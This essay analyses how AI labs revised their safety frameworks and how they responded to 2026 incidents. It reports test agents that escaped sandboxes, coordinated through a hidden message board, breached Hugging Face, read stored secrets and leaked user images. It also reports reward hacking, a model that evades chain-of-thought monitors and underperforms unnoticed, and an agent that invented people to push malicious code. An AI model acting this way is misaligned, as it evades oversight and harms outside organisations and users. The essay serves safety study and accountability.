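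Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic also gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of such a theft, and that the main danger from weapons-related abilities came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That month, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to a model for the first time.

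Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the central promise, describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had planned, for a later safety level, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. That security now appears only in the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them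 unilaterally".

Anthropic also stopped specifying protections for levels beyond the next one. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals. Anthropic gave up the promise of wider margins for stronger models, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not weaken any protection already in place.

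Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. One, a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reported success in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target.

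The other new document is a *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, and it must explain whether their benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risk from its own models even when it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

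An outside review is automatically required only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits important information. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but Anthropic now has to show the complete report only to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance as it had previously promised.

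### A threshold that kept changing

The threshold for automating AI research shows how hard it can be to tell clarification from drift. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two such thresholds. A model would pass the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a case that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing bad aims of its own and reduced them to acceptable levels.

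On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower threshold and kept the higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' output. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were only keeping overall progress from slowing.

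Each change has a plausible reason, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic made three revisions in under five months. One removed the lower of two thresholds, and another ruled out a way of reaching the remaining threshold. It is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic was doing what NASA did when it redefined a cracked turbine blade.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic addressed the threshold of twice the baseline rate of progress in an investor prospectus, saying it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A week earlier, it had acknowledged that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR had already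 calculated, from figures in Anthropic's private risk report, that progress by mid-July was 1.97 times the baseline rate. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

Under the 2023 policy, a lab that reached a threshold had to stop unless the matching protections were ready. If Anthropic reaches this threshold, it is committed to doing ambitious security research, checking its models' alignment systematically and keeping logs of all its critical AI development. It will use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It has to pause only in some situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

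### How often do revisions weaken a promise?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure the direction of such changes across the industry. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 texts in all, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each had become stronger or weaker, had disappeared, had moved to a less binding place or was new. A *commitment* was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, however weakly. A change was *material* if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, its trigger or the action it required.

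Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
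| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI published a beta version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The beta sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, in four areas. Version 2 kept only the top two levels and removed persuasion from the tracked areas. In the beta, OpenAI also committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Zhu found that version 2 keeps only a clause on outside testing that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and that OpenAI's list of twelve changes does not mention this one.

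Google DeepMind has both strengthened and weakened its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, but weakened more existing commitments than it strengthened. Version 3.1, released in 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened. DeepMind also removed a number from its threshold for AI research. It had set the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later changed this to "from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but without the number, it is harder for anyone to show that DeepMind has crossed the threshold.

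xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published five versions since February 2025 and has never explained what it changed. Across its four revisions, Zhu counted 43 commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved, and 23 that became stronger.

### Which changes do the companies point out?

Zhu also found that, for 64% of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed. The companies had mentioned about half of these changes, but only in general terms, for instance by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive. These figures exclude xAI, which gave no account.

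The accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, and they missed a larger share of the weakenings in seven of eight revisions. Anthropic was the only company to publish marked-up comparisons of its texts, which show every change, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. When it explained that version, it discussed at length why it had given up unilateral promises but didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

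The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her account of Challenger, also described *structural secrecy*, in which specialists each see their own part of an organisation and nobody sees how far the whole has departed from its rules. Zhu thinks this could explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they leave out more weakenings than strengthenings. A better explanation may be that organisations describe rules they add more readily than rules they relax. That needn't involve intent to deceive, since the people who write a changelog may be proud of the new parts.

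These numbers measure changes in the labs' written policies, not their conduct. A lab can drop a promise but still maintain the protection, as Anthropic did with much of its existing security, or neglect a promise that remains in its policy. Every commitment also counts equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts no more than dropping a detail about testing. When a company replaces a long list of safeguards with one general standard, the method can record many weakenings even if the standard is just as demanding. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, though excluding them only lowers the 75% to 70%.

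The coding is a further weakness. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu decided the doubtful cases, and no second human coded the data independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and classified 78% and 77% of the changes to existing commitments as weakening, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding. It therefore seems that most changes did weaken the commitments, though the exact share is uncertain.

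Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, came to a similar view by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company doesn't explain its changes.

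Every company scored below 25% for saying how much risk it would accept. A lab that never states this figure can shrink its safety margin without changing any number that an outsider could check. The low scores aren't only due to the science being young, since a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

### Did the clean record drive the loosening?

Anthropic has explained its revisions more fully than the other labs have, and it has not cited the absence of a catastrophe as a reason for any of them. Its stated reasons fall into four groups.

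The main reason Anthropic gives in version 3.0 is competition. It argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The thresholds also turned out to be unclear. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it called them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory to assess the risk. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

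Anthropic also points to the lack of regulation. When it made its plans in 2023, it assumed that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher levels, and would help with protections that no company could manage alone. Instead, it writes, government action "has moved slowly". No company can currently meet RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

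The last group of reasons comes from experience and accounts for most of the changes in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had learned that frequent testing led to rushed tests, that lists of safeguards went out of date, and that an early sign of self-replication was less alarming than the company had feared.

Some of the changes based on experience, especially the one about self-replication, reflect a lower estimate of the risk. Anthropic based even that change on a better understanding of the threat, not on a series of releases that caused no catastrophe. Competition and missing regulation, by contrast, are reasons to tolerate more risk. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argued that it might have to release future models without the protections it had considered necessary in 2023, not that those models would be less dangerous than it had thought then.

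A lab that can't tell whether it has passed a danger threshold would ordinarily need a wider safety margin, so ambiguous thresholds are an odd reason for loosening. Anthropic followed this reasoning for individual models, applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. It cited ambiguity as a reason to change the policy because uncertain results made "a weak external case" for getting other companies and governments to act.

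The lack of a catastrophe may still have affected the policies indirectly. A highly visible disaster would probably have brought regulation and made rivals more careful, which might have removed two of Anthropic's four reasons. The policy documents can't confirm that guess, or show whether years without a catastrophe made their writers more relaxed. The small, separately reasonable cuts between 2024 and 2025 resemble what Starbuck and Milliken described, but a lab honestly correcting its early guesses would produce much the same pattern.

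Anthropic's chief executive has come closest to citing the record directly. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "our track record validates the overall strategy", but he was defending the decision to build frontier models at all, in an essay that calls for slowing down.

### Was it better to drop the promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it partly by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. As Williams and Freund summarise his argument, such a declaration would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, and avoiding it would have given people a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

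Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

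They still have substantial worries. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public anger and perhaps intervention by a regulator, but one that reports high risk and releases the model anyway probably won't. Other labs that copied Anthropic's framework may now copy the loosening without the extra reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is largely "grading its own homework". At METR, the concern was "frog-boiling", in which danger rises so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm.

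Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 gives some support to each side. The company declared, based on a forecast and before it had to, that it had met its most serious threshold, which was once supposed to make a lab stop. Karnofsky's argument would lead one to expect this once a declaration no longer carried the threat of a pause, though nobody can know whether Anthropic would have been slower to admit it under the old rules. But the declaration caused very little alarm. It came in an amendment to a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Readers also can't see enough of the forecasts to judge them.

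The loss may be smaller than it looks, because a promise that a lab will drop as soon as it becomes hard to keep doesn't provide much of a safety margin. There is still some loss, since the promise made people inside the company build protections they might otherwise have put off. Anthropic counts this among the old policy's successes.

### Tighter margins without an accident

The clearest example of such protections is the set Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. They included filters that Anthropic had developed to comply with the RSP, which check both users' requests and the model's answers. The company later reported that it had been able to put the protections in place by itself at a reasonable cost. It applied them before any attack had happened and without proof that the model was dangerous. The conditional promise worked as intended because it put the burden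 of proof on Anthropic, so doubt counted in favour of caution.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the public although its RSP didn't require it to. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that defenders could start on repairs before attackers had anything similar. The RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0, published less than two months earlier, had removed its references to them. At the beginning of April, version 3.1 had added a reminder that Anthropic remained free to pause development or deployment even where the policy did not require it.

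Both decisions went beyond what the weak asymmetric rule requires, but they don't support the strong one. Anthropic based them on what the models could do, not on how many releases had passed without catastrophe, so a lab with no release history would have had the same reasons.

Mythos Preview is also a reason not to read too much into the count of weakened commitments, because Anthropic tightened its practice just after it had loosened its written policy. It also paused general releases that November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a company can more easily remove a margin it keeps at its own discretion than one it has promised to keep. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everybody without breaching any written threshold, and an outside reviewer who checked its conduct against its policy would have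 found nothing wrong.

### What the law requires when a lab revises its policy

Two sets of rules now make it harder for a lab to change its safety framework quietly. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation.

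The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

Neither set of duties prevents a lab from loosening its margins. A company can satisfy the California law by explaining that competition has made an old commitment unrealistic. The fines could even discourage firm promises, since a company can't violate a commitment that it never wrote down or that it worded loosely enough.

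Zhu argues that the rules also require the wrong kind of explanation. A justification explains why a framework changed but can leave out most of what changed, and a changelog can meet the European standard with a line as vague as "less prescriptive". Company accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the Californian law took effect, and 67% in the five after it. These are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign yet of an improvement.

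Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up comparison of the old and new texts would do most of this automatically. The list would make the weak asymmetric rule much easier to apply, because a regulator could ask what evidence supports each weakening. Readers also need access to the old text. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, with a changelog that describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so only people who have copies can check whether the changelog is complete.

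## What did the labs do after the incidents of 2026?

A lab's written policy is only partial evidence of how it will behave when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were near misses rather than catastrophes, so both companies still had clean records in the sense used here. The companies have described in unusual detail what warnings they had, what they paused and why they started again.

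### The Hugging Face incident by date

OpenAI tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks to decide what safeguards they need. It runs the models as *agents*, which work through long tasks by themselves, and turns off some of their usual protections so the results reflect their full abilities. To contain the danger, it puts each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The agents in these tests weren't supposed to reach the open internet or communicate with one another.

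The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Carried on |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
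| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out that system, and staff found that someone or something had taken control of it | Opened a security incident and closed the known holes |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents escaped again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
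| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | No new warning | Told the public |

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. They were looking for answers to their test, and they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data from Hugging Face.

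The agents did little damage compared with the access they had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's controls had failed by then, and the harm stayed limited mostly because the agents were only pursuing a good test score. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage.

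### Why did the warnings change so little?

OpenAI partly blames how information moved inside the company. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the staff who responded to the June alert had traced the activity to it only eight days before the incident. The leaders therefore treated the outage as a security fault. They closed the route the agents had used, withdrew the exposed credentials and had the system rebuilt, which erased the messages as a side effect.

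These repairs were sensible, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out. Agents found another way out the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI also had monitoring that would have helped, but it wasn't running on these tests. Its automated monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had applied them mainly to its own staff's use of strong models and to major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved them with hindsight.

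The tests also lacked the protections around OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had kept a thinner safety margin in its own tests, where it ran its strongest models, than in its public products. Years of releases without a catastrophe could not have revealed this, because the danger was in work done before release.

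The test itself made matters worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common, and had sometimes been rewarded, in an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. The model had also trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. By not responding to the May warning, OpenAI missed a chance to learn and may also have let the model practise the misbehaviour.

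In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account of the same date it wrote that they "should have". "Should" seems right, at least for 5 July, because agents had by then taken over one of the company's systems, which is the kind of bad outcome that the weak asymmetric rule is meant for. OpenAI did tighten its safety margins, but only against a repeat of the same break-in. It responded to the outage but not to the less obvious signs, much as people in experiments tend to respond to near misses only when they leave visible damage.

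### The first pause

Between 20 and 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. It also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the pause and said that the largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

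The lasting change was in monitoring, which OpenAI now requires for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the incident, can use tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing is needed for as long as OpenAI keeps the safety margin.

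It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its forthcoming model, Astra, gave it another reason to act. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

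OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Forlini notes that the company's policy had already committed it to pausing development at this threshold. The written commitment therefore had some effect, and OpenAI acted on suspicion, before anyone had been harmed or had shown that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the pause was partial, because work that met the new rules continued.

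### On what grounds did OpenAI release Astra?

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first warning about it.

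OpenAI's evidence was mostly about the model itself, which is better evidence than a series of releases without incident. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI added live monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

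The score of zero on the trap test is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI designed the test to resemble a failure it already knew about, after it had begun training its models to avoid that kind of failure, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, describes a more serious problem. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, OpenAI had just made reading a model's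 reasoning a central part of its new safety margin when it released a model on which that method works less well.

### The second escape

In early September, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who found the labs' slowdowns too ad hoc, also complained that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got out of its sandbox and sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its August improvements.

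Detection had improved much since the summer, when about eight weeks passed between the first sign and the end of the tests. In the later escape, monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August procedure was meant to pause the most serious cases within about half an hour of an alert.

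In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, in response to an escape that did little harm as far as is known. It said it would not restart until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming". These terms were better than July's because the company stated them in advance and required further testing as well as a fix. The pause was also much longer. It lasted about a month, until 23 October, whereas in July OpenAI had resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

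Before it restarted training, OpenAI moved it into offline environments, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes, and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that the company barred internet access before it resumed. Finding weaknesses this way is much better than waiting for an escape. However, OpenAI had also attacked its own defences during the August pause and missed the route that an agent took in September, so a sandbox that survives such an exercise may still fail.

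The known incidents were also only part of the total. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more cases, from before 20 July, in which agents under test acted without permission on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that, in another case, a model turned a wiki page into a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this while it was dealing with Hugging Face. Anyone who judged OpenAI's safety margins in June by its public record of incidents would have relied on a badly incomplete list.

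### Anthropic and the UK test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet.

Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a July test that included Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, all but two of which involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a genuine open-source project and invented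 people to persuade its maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed because a human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tests and most of the training had resumed, and it had added a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Partners who test models with reduced safeguards must now commit to keeping the models off the internet by default, checking that each task can be solved, and having the model try to break out under supervision before the real test. Anthropic also gave METR access for an initial eight weeks to investigate the three incidents that Anthropic itself had found, according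 to a separate Anthropic post.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and partly to "motivated reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so it too had some warning.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had tightened its safety margins substantially before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. To see what this effort might have prevented, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments where it knew cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of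 its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a lab can act on early signs, though it comes from Anthropic's own experiment. By Anthropic's account, the effort still missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Both companies had focused their protections on training and customers, with fewer around the tests meant to warn them of danger.

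Anthropic may then have loosened one outside check. It released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, reportedly giving comparable American organisations access but not letting the UK institute, which had just exposed a serious problem, test the model first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. Politics may explain it better than the July test does.

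### Anthropic's delay in November

By 30 November, Anthropic had moved from responding to particular events to taking broader precautions. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day wait before using each new model for research into making AI more capable. The wait gives staff some time to notice a problem before a model helps to build its successor.

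Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In his essay, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on choices, including whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong, and is not fixed as if they were "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice." He still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks companies must now slow down enough to steer safely.

The six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled its effect in a December 2026 response to the essay, and their median estimate was 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible when only one company delays one stage of its work, because its rivals keep training and its own researchers can make progress on other things.

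However, the forecast is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well Anthropic will control them. Six weeks is long enough for substantial security work, since OpenAI rebuilt and attacked its training environment in about a month. If Anthropic uses the time to close a hole through which someone could have stolen its next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it slows the field by only two days; otherwise, it will have achieved little.

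### Did the labs tighten in time?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports her argument that pacing AI means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. OpenAI's two-week pause does badly by that measure, because another agent had escaped by 20 September. The month-long pause that followed fits her definition better, because its length depended on stated conditions.

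Others thought the labs had acted too late. Nolan quotes an online commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". Marcus complains in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people keep meeting AI's problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought".

The dates support much of this criticism. OpenAI had at least three chances to stop between late May and early July, and stopping at any of them would have caused little disruption. Halting one set of tests on 27 June, for example, would have delayed some results. Instead, the company lost two weeks of training. Forlini reports experts' estimates that it also spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the break-in.

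The labs also tightened at times when no harm had occurred. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, and Anthropic made its changes in April and November without an accident. The labs seem to have responded well to harm to outsiders and to results that came close to a threshold they had written down. They responded much worse to ambiguous signs inside the company that matched no threshold, and these signs came first.

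### An ordinary security failure or a last warning?

Some people thought the alarm over Hugging Face was excessive. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, accepts that AI is making real advances in offensive security but urges his colleagues to "take a step back". The break-in can reasonably be treated as a familiar kind of failure, because the sandbox had holes, the monitors were off, and warnings did not reach the people in charge. OpenAI believes the protections it already used for its public products would have prevented the break-in.

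OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes it as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the company still thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". The dozens of other cases and the September escape make a rare confluence hard to believe. Anthropic's incidents are further evidence against a purely technical explanation, since its models found an open connection and attacked real systems through it without having to break out of anything. Ordinary security would have stopped most of these incidents, but a hole in a sandbox is dangerous only if the software inside will look for it and use it.

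The sceptical view is hardly more reassuring about labs' safety margins. If capable companies make ordinary mistakes while testing their most dangerous models, their margins have to be wide enough to cover such mistakes.

Ajeya Cotra has suggested that this may be the last warning shot, meaning a failure bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Taken literally, the suggestion already looks doubtful, because the September escape was another small failure and OpenAI caught it within minutes. But OpenAI caught it by monitoring, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If a later model did so without being told, OpenAI might see fewer incidents while the danger grew. The company draws a similar lesson from its own results, saying it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its chain of thought.

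## Can one lab keep wider margins while its rivals do not?

The argument that labs give most often for thinner margins is about competition and doesn't depend on their clean records. They say that if a careful lab slows down, less careful labs will take the lead, and the world may end up in more danger than if the careful lab had continued. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly for this reason. It added that responsible developers who fell behind "would lose their ability to do safety research".

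The argument holds only if the wider margin delays the leader enough that it loses its lead, the rivals are less careful, they keep the same pace when the leader slows, and it matters who gets there first.

### Would a careful lab lose its lead?

Many margins cost a lab money without slowing it down. A filter that stops more harmless requests, for example, annoys customers but doesn't delay the next model. A reputation for safety can even help a lab attract customers and staff, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI.

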